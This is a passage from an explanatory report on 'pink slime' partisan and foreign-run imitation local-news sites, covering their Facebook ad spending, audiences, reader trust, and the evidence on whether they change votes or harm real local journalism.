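Timpone did not answer the investigators' detailed questions. He replied that the Mount Vernon News was preparing its own story about ProPublica and Floodlight's "efforts to promote taxpayer-funded 'solar energy' businesses." He had earlier told Utah's Deseret News that his sites had no political leaning and were "data-driven and fact-centric." Cameron's lawyers said in 2022 that Pipeline Advisors "has never received pac funding." Two PACs had reported payments to that company, and the lawyers did not explain the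 discrepancy.

### Courier Newsroom's advertising

The largest known spender on the Democratic side is Courier Newsroom, the network that rejects the pink slime label and employs real reporters. Its outlets spent more than $6 million on political ads on Meta's platforms in October 2024. Only the Trump and Harris campaigns spent more, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Courier Newsroom Spent Big on a Meta Ad Blitz in October*. The figure is conservative because Meta publishes a price range for each ad and the researchers added up the minimums.

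Courier concentrated its ad spending on Pennsylvania, Michigan and North Carolina. It uploaded lists of contact details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, to Meta, which showed the ads to the people listed. The source of the lists is unknown. Most of Courier's outlets reached more women than men, often with ads about reproductive rights. Seven ads from The Keystone, its Pennsylvania outlet, went only to men and appeared to address Black voters, with lines such as "Where's Trump's policy for black men?"

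Much of the advertising aimed to get people to vote. Of the 48 ads that cost at least $30,000 each, 35 directed users to voting information, which a newsroom might also publish. Others were closer to campaign material than to journalism. One sent viewers to Kamala Harris's official website, and another recruited people for a program that offered up to $400 for talking to friends and family about voting for Democrats.

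Tara McGowan, Courier's founder, had answered this kind of criticism in 2019. She told Bloomberg that many people would see the company as an affront to journalistic integrity because it was not balanced, but that "balance does not exist anymore." Without new models for journalism, she argued, the information war would go to "verified liars pouring millions of dollars into Facebook." In these remarks she defended taking sides but did not address the complaint about who funds Courier.

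US law does not require Courier to disclose who funds it. A conservative nonprofit asked the Federal Election Commission to treat Courier as a political committee, which would have required it to report its donors and spending. The commission unanimously refused in 2022, finding that Courier qualified for the press exemption. McGowan's company Good Information Inc. has owned Courier since 2021. It does not face the reporting rules for nonprofits because it is a public benefit corporation, but it names a few investors on its website.

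Republican-aligned sites have also avoided campaign regulation. A case accusing LGIS, Timpone's Illinois company, of disguising campaign material as community newspapers was dismissed in 2019.

Part of Metric Media's income is public because PACs and nonprofits must report what they pay it. Courier's ad spending on Meta is public because Meta publishes an archive of political ads, but most of Courier's income is not. The $14 million and $6 million figures are not comparable, because the first is Metric Media's income over two years and the second is Courier's spending in one month.

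### Facebook ads on both sides

*Trends of Pink Slime Journalism Advertisement Expenditure and Spread on Facebook* (Lepird, Ng and Carley, 2025; final version 2026) is a Carnegie Mellon University study of 14,581 ads that 310 Facebook pages ran between 2018 and 2024. The ads linked to 383 domains. Spending on the ads rose from about $200,000 in 2019 to $1.1 million in 2020, and from $544,000 in 2023 to almost $8 million in 2024.

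| Network | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | Women's share of audience | Share aged 55 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier Newsroom (left) | $910,000 | None found | $6.9 million | 57% | 22% |
| American Independent (left) | None found | $332,000 | $65,000 | 70% | 34% |
| Metric Media (right) | $209,000 | $400,000 | $977,000 | 43% | 53% |

Courier was responsible for most of the jump in 2024 and accounted for 87% of that year's total. Metric Media's spending grew more steadily, roughly doubling from one election to the next. Over the whole period the two left-leaning networks bought about four-fifths of the advertising, although Metric Media runs far more sites. Metric Media has relied more on printed newspapers and, until recently, on free Facebook posts. Pages sharing its stories made about 393,000 posts in 2020 but fewer than 5,000 in the first eight months of 2024.

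Ads from left-leaning networks reached more women and younger people, while Metric Media's ads reached more men and older people. The researchers describe this as targeting, but their figures show who saw the ads, which also depends on Meta's delivery system. The split may therefore not be entirely the advertisers' choice.

Ad spending followed the same swing-state pattern as the sites. The researchers compared spending with eight characteristics of each state, including wealth, education and rural population. Only the margin of the 2020 presidential vote had a significant correlation with spending, about −0.5 in both 2022 and 2024, meaning that states with closer votes drew more money.

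Many ads used the same template as the articles. One 2022 headline about inflation gave Arizona's figure in one version and Michigan's in another. In the fall of 2020, Metric Media's ads often appealed to Catholics, and one of these warned Wisconsin parents about Biden's position on school choice. In 2022, nine American Independent ads criticizing Herschel Walker, the Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, drew more than 3 million views. Between elections, the networks advertised duller material, such as a court ruling on turnpike tolls. Lepird and colleagues suggest that this may help the pages pass as trustworthy local outlets, which is plausible but untested.

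The researchers also found that sites with more advertising appeared more often in Facebook groups, and concluded that the ads had increased this sharing. But the correlation was modest and could arise because networks advertise their most popular sites. The sharing also may not have been spontaneous. In *Stealth Partisan Outlets Exploit Trust in Local Journalism* (Williams, 2026), Lynnette Ng, one of the researchers, described groups as a convenient way for operators to spread stories.

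The study's totals are probably too low. *Meta is making millions off political ads from fake ‘pink slime’ newsrooms* (Alba, 2022) reported a NewsGuard estimate of $3.94 million for 2022 up to late October, more than five times what the Carnegie Mellon team found for the full year. The team searched for ads under the names of organizations it already knew, and did not search for the Main Street Sentinel. NewsGuard's *Misinformation Monitor* (2022) includes as an example the Sentinel's abortion ad about Tudor Dixon, a candidate for governor of Michigan.

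### The 2026 midterms

The California Courier, which has no connection to Courier Newsroom, does not disclose who owns or funds it, though its Facebook page states, "Our mission is transparency." It has spent more than $80,000 on Facebook ads since 2021, many of them attacking California Democrats. In 2025 it advertised against Proposition 50, the redistricting measure that voters approved that November.

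The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?* found signs linking the site to the Lincoln Media Foundation, which is tied to the Lincoln Club, a conservative donor group in Orange County. One of the site's few named writers described himself as a content creator for the foundation. The site also promoted a documentary about the Palisades fire an hour after the foundation did, without mentioning the foundation. These signs are suggestive but don't prove ownership, and neither the site nor the Lincoln groups responded to questions.

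In 2024 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation, found several sites that looked like local news outlets and named Lincoln Media deep in their privacy policies. One was the Keystone Courier. The Carnegie Mellon team searched for "Keystone Courier" when it collected Courier Newsroom's ads, so it may have attributed some conservative spending to the progressive network.

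Metric Media was also active in the midterms. Its Scranton Reporter, in a Pennsylvania district with a close House race, ran many articles about the Republican incumbent's grants and roundtables but did not cover the race as a whole, according to Williams.

In October 2026, Huo investigated a group of lookalike House-race sites for NPR. The sites favored Democrats, and their origin was unknown. ChatGPT drew on them in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. When a chatbot uses a site's text, the text can reach people who never visit the site and may not notice the unfamiliar name of the source. Google's example suggests that AI companies can limit the problem.

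### Foreign fronts and chatbots

Foreign operators have also posed as local news outlets. NewsGuard attributed 167 sites to the Russian-linked network of John Mark Dougan, the former Florida sheriff's deputy now in Moscow, and included 64 of them in its June 2024 count of fake local outlets. The network spread false stories, including claims that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, smuggled cocaine and that the CIA was working with Ukraine to damage Trump's campaign.

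The Boston Times, one of Dougan's sites, mixed political stories of this kind with lurid crime and minor news from New York. It claimed to have been "a beacon of journalistic integrity" since 1972, but Media Nation found no sign that it had existed until recently. The site promised readers "Truth and Uboutelicy," a garbled phrase that probably came from an image generator. It did not appear in a Google search in 2024, but probable bot accounts were promoting its stories on Twitter.

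Chatbots gave the network another way to reach people. In June 2024 NewsGuard asked ten of them about false stories linked to Dougan's sites, and they repeated the claims in roughly a third of their answers, sometimes citing the fake newspapers as sources. NewsGuard wrote some of the prompts to elicit false answers, so an ordinary user would probably have seen fewer errors. Its figure also doesn't cover the newer models that have since replaced the ones it tested. But ChatGPT's use of the House-race sites in 2026 shows that at least one leading chatbot could still treat an imitation local outlet as real.

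## How many people read the sites and how they are affected

Few Americans appear to visit pink slime sites, and most of those who do read very little. A small audience could still matter if readers trust what they find, if it changes how they vote, or if the sites weaken real local news. Researchers have studied each possibility, but often using different kinds of sites, so a result about one kind may not hold for another.

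### Who visits

The best evidence on visits comes from browsing records. *The Consumption of Pink Slime Journalism*, by Moore, Dahlke and colleagues, analyzed the web browsing of American adults in the months around the 2020 election. It found that 3.7% of adults visited a pink slime site at least once, compared with 36.4% who visited a local news site and 39.1% who visited a known misinformation site.

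If the sample represents the country, 3.7% is nine to ten million people. But the heaviest reader in the data opened only 10 articles, probably in a single session, as Dahlke explained in the Local News Initiative's *As ‘pink slime’ aims to fill local news vacuum, is anyone reading?* Someone following the QAnon conspiracy theory, by contrast, might visit related sites hundreds or thousands of times.

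Nobody in the data read the stories about gas prices or professional licenses, although such stories made up well over half of the sites' output. Tong's team found rough political balance in what the networks published, but this is less reassuring because visitors saw only a small and unrepresentative part of it.

People under 30 and Biden supporters visited pink slime sites more often than others did, though the numbers were small. The usual audience for online misinformation tends to be older, white and conservative. The researchers' inclusion of Courier Newsroom may explain the difference, because its Facebook ads tended to reach younger people. If so, fewer than 3.7% of adults visited a site without a newsroom.

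Moore and colleagues found no relationship between living in a news desert and visiting a pink slime site. The average pink slime article was about 500 miles from the reader's home, which suggests that many visitors were not residents looking for news of their town. The average for real local news was also high, at about 600 miles. The study had so few visitors to pink slime sites that it could have missed a modest relationship, but it found no evidence that people turn to these sites when their newspaper closes.

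Browsing records leave out people who saw a headline on Facebook without clicking or received a printed edition in the mail. Penny Abernathy, who studies local news at Northwestern University, told the Local News Initiative that visits are the wrong measure because the sites aim to post something so divisive that it spreads on social media. In May 2022, for example, Metric Media's West Cook News falsely reported that a high school near Chicago was introducing race-based grading. The story spread to national conservative outlets despite the school's denials. Nikki Usher, a communication researcher at the University of San Diego, responded that the sites' stories go viral as rarely as other local stories do.

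*How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* measured the posts people actually saw, including those reshared by outside accounts. A count of site visits can miss much of this exposure. The networks reached a large number of users, but that reach was highly concentrated. Deceptive accounts differ from fake local outlets, though a pink slime story can spread in the same way.

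The browsing data also predate current language models, so they don't cover the newer AI sites or chatbot answers that draw on those sites. But more sites don't necessarily mean more readers. Prism News had over 200 sites and admitted that most got very little traffic.

### Whether readers trust them

A local-sounding name makes an unfamiliar outlet more believable. *Can Americans' Trust in Local News Be Trusted?* (Peterson, Darr and colleagues, 2025) reports survey experiments in which people trusted outlets more when their names contained a local cue. Respondents also rated real digital sources that covered their own community, and they trusted unreliable sources with a local focus more than some high-quality sources without one.

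Posing as a newspaper may not make a site more credible, though. In an earlier survey experiment, *How Sticky Is Pink Slime?*, Darr (2023) showed people the same headline attributed to a fake local newspaper, a fake local website or a real television station. Participants found the fake website as credible as the television station, but the fake newspaper less credible than either. The experiment measured reactions to a single headline, which is roughly what a person scrolling through a feed would see.

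Sara Rafsky's study for the Tow Center (2022) followed readers for longer. In June 2021, 90 people in 35 states and Washington, D.C., each spent six days with a site connected to Metric Media's networks. None had come across their assigned site before. They recorded their first impressions, kept a diary for five days and gave a final assessment. The researchers told them only at the end that the study was about partisan networks.

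More than a third of participants began with a favorable impression, often because the site looked professional or had no paywall. By the end, more than two-thirds had a negative one. Their most common complaint was the lack of fresh, relevant news, and politics came up less often. A majority considered the sites untrustworthy, but a very narrow majority rated the coverage as fair and balanced. Only about a third said they saw a conservative bias. Some thought the many figures in the automated stories were a sign of neutrality.

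Most participants didn't look up who owned their site until the researchers asked them to. Many then found only a company name, or nothing. None of those who had called their site trustworthy, fair and unbiased indicated that this changed their assessment.

The Tow Center studied ninety volunteers with an interest in local news, so its results can't show what share of Americans would react this way, and it doesn't claim that they do. The researchers left out sites that had published nothing new in the previous week, which favored the sites. However, the volunteers visited more than once and could see that the homepages were stale. Ordinary visitors rarely come back, so the volunteers' first impressions are a better guide to how someone arriving from a search result would react.

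Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist at Yale, showed participants both algorithmic sites and real ones. Some participants also received a tip sheet on how to check bylines and find out about a site. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pink slime alert* reports that 46% of those without the tip sheet preferred the algorithmic site, compared with 41% of those who had it.

DeLuca's 46% is below the roughly 50% expected if people chose between the two sites at random. Preferring a site is also different from believing that it is a real newspaper. A reader might recognize automated copy and still like the page because it has fewer intrusive ads, one of the explanations the magazine offers. *What is Pink Slime?* (Gallagher, 2026), an article on teaching children media literacy, therefore seems to overstate the result when it cites Yale researchers as finding that people "often trust these fake local news sites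 more than real ones."

The tip sheet results fit that explanation, since people used its advice and many still preferred the algorithmic site. The sheet may not have changed anyone's preference, though. If each person made one choice, a five-point difference would need about 750 people in each group to be statistically significant, and the magazine doesn't give the sample size. The result is still uncomfortable for real newsrooms, because their sites won by only a small margin.

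Telling readers that AI wrote an article lowers their trust slightly. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon had 1,483 Americans read one of three AI-generated stories from an invented outlet called Intelligent Press. The stories covered the film "Barbie," a summit of world leaders and the investigation of Hunter Biden. Some versions carried a label disclosing the use of AI, some listed the articles the software had drawn on, and some had both or neither.

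Readers who saw an AI label rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.5 out of 10 on average, versus 5.9 for those who didn't, but they considered the articles just as accurate and fair as the other readers did. Trust was lower mainly among people who already trusted the news and knew how journalists work, and the difference largely disappeared when the article listed its sources.

More than four-fifths of participants wanted news organizations to disclose their use of AI, but doing so prominently puts an operator at a slight disadvantage. That may help explain why Surround Sound Media mentions AI only on its "About" page. Participants rated an outlet they had never heard of 5.9, above the midpoint of the scale, after reading one machine-written story. They were younger, better educated and more liberal than the public, so other readers may react differently.

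### Whether they change votes

Most of the direct evidence on how the sites affect votes comes from Courier Newsroom's tests of its own work. Courier employs local reporters and pays to reach selected voters, so its success would not show that a site full of templated articles can influence votes. Courier also has an interest in good results. Its communications director said the main purpose of the testing was to validate its model to outside partners, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Progressive News Network, Courier, Keeps a Foot in Eight Swing States* (2022). Some of its backers have political aims. Planned Parenthood, for example, gave Courier $250,000 between June 2021 and June 2022, according to the news outlet NOTUS.

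The largest test took place before Virginia's 2021 state election. Courier promoted local political news on social media to a pool of about 1 million voters, and Courier's *Case Study* reports a statistically significant 0.2% rise in turnout. If this means percentage points, half of the pool saw the news, and about half of each group voted, the gain would be about 1,000 votes. Under the same assumptions, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 0.2 points, so the effect is at the edge of what the test could detect. Adjusting for people's voting history would make the test more sensitive.

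Courier's *Local Newsletters Proven to Move Voters Ahead of Key Election* reports a much larger figure from a test of its newsletter. Net support for Democratic candidates rose five points more among subscribers who received political news than among those who did not. In October 2022, Courier sent a political survey to 391,356 subscribers, and 4,088 (about 1%) answered. Courier divided them into two groups, then sent one the usual newsletter and the other a nearly identical one without the political stories. It surveyed both groups again two days after the midterms.

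Net support usually means the share backing Democrats minus the share backing Republicans. A five-point change could therefore mean that 5% of readers went from undecided to supporting one party, or that 2.5% switched parties.

Courier's account gives neither a margin of error nor the number of people who answered the second survey. A rough margin is possible with some assumptions. Score each reader 1 for supporting Democrats, −1 for supporting Republicans and 0 for neither, and suppose that one reader in five moved by one step between the surveys. The standard deviation of the change, *s*, is then about 0.45. For two groups of *n* readers each, the 95% margin of error is:

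> 1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

If all 4,088 people answered the second survey, the margin of error is about 2.7 points and the five-point result is very unlikely to be due to chance. If only a quarter answered, the margin is about 5.5 points and the result could be due to chance. Courier would have needed roughly 1,200 replies to bring the margin down to five points.

The low response rate is a bigger problem than the margin. Even if Courier assigned people to the groups at random, the 1% who answered were probably more loyal than the other 99%, who might not have shifted in the same way. Readers who disliked the political stories may also have skipped the second survey, which would make the remaining group look more Democratic. Courier found the largest effect among people who had subscribed for more than eight months, and pink slime sites appear to have few such long-term readers, based on the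 browsing data.

In a Michigan test that ended in August 2022, Courier showed 5,200 voters a Facebook ad for an article on public opposition to banning abortion. Opposition to a ban rose by four points. Courier's data adviser told Columbia Journalism Review that the best television ads move opinion by 1.2 to 1.5 points, but an answer about one issue is probably easier to shift than a vote. Courier had begun running abortion-related Facebook ads in May, before the test, and increased them afterward. By mid-November it had spent about $800,000 on them that year, although the Carnegie Mellon team found no Courier ads for 2022.

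The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm* states that a $49,000 ad campaign in twelve Iowa counties produced roughly 3,300 additional votes, which would be about $15 a vote. It attributes the figure to the case studies of a "pink-slime network" that it doesn't name. Courier is a likely source because its newsletter report mentions a test in Iowa.

The Iowa figure is also hard to reconcile with the Virginia result. At Virginia's 0.2 points, a campaign would have to reach 1.65 million people to gain 3,300 votes. That is about half of Iowa's population, and the campaign covered only twelve of the state's 99 counties. Either the ads worked far better in Iowa or the estimate is too high. Without the original test, the claim is poor evidence that such campaigns work.

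Independent researchers Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues tested political advertising on a larger scale in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. Working with Meta, they removed all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 election. The experiment involved 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Facebook users who kept their ads saw an average of 23 political ads a week. Removing political ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout or candidate preference.

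This doesn't contradict Courier's Virginia result, because the study would have missed an effect of 0.2 percentage points. The paper gives the upper bound on the turnout effect as "0.0069 percentage points," but the correct figure is almost certainly 0.69 points. The analysis coded turnout from 0 to 1, so 0.0069 on that scale equals 0.69 percentage points, and a study of this size could not detect an effect as small as the printed figure.

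The five-point newsletter result is harder to reconcile with the experiment. Allcott and colleagues can rule out that all the political ads in a person's feed shifted the presidential vote by more than about 2.7 points, on a similar scale from −1 to 1. A familiar newsletter might persuade people more than ads do, and voters knew Trump and Biden far better than they know most midterm candidates. The researchers note that ads may have a larger effect earlier in a campaign and in less polarized elections, and that their results apply only to people who agreed to take part.

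*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports another experiment from the same election. Consenting users saw about 70% less content from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation, and this had no measurable effect on their attitudes. Together, the two experiments make large effects on a presidential election unlikely. They are less informative about a local contest such as the Knox County primary, where voters have few other sources and a small number of votes can decide the result.

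Printed editions may affect voters differently. In a 2009 study by Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan, people who received either the Washington Post or the more conservative Washington Times became 7.2 percentage points more likely overall to vote for the Democratic candidate. J-PAL, a research center that runs and summarizes field experiments, concludes that exposure to news mattered more than its slant. A delivered newspaper can therefore influence votes, but not necessarily in the direction its publisher wants. However, the study used real newspapers, and a few mailed issues of an unfamiliar title may work more like campaign flyers. Usher doubted that it would matter much if a mailer looked like a newspaper.

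### Effects on real local news

Pink slime sites have so few visitors that they probably take little traffic directly from real newsrooms. The exceptions are cases like Prism's, where a site competes with the reporter whose work it has rewritten. Philip Napoli, who worked on the Duke study of Metric Media, is more concerned about the damage to journalism's credibility, which he described to the Local News Initiative as "death by a thousand cuts." If people learn that some local news sites are fake, they may start to doubt the real ones.

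An experiment conducted with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a major German national daily, suggests that such doubt can have mixed effects. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), Campante, Durante and colleagues showed randomly chosen readers how difficult it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. This lowered trust in news by 0.1 standard deviations, and trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung also fell. Yet daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterward. Five months later, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher, which cut the cancellation rate by about a third.

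Campante and colleagues explain that a trustworthy source becomes more valuable when misinformation is common, even if people trust news in general less. Their experiment was about images, though, and its participants already read a well-known newspaper. Someone who learns that local news sites can be fake may respond the same way if there is an established local paper to turn to. A news desert has no such paper, so trust in news could fall there without a trustworthy paper gaining readers.
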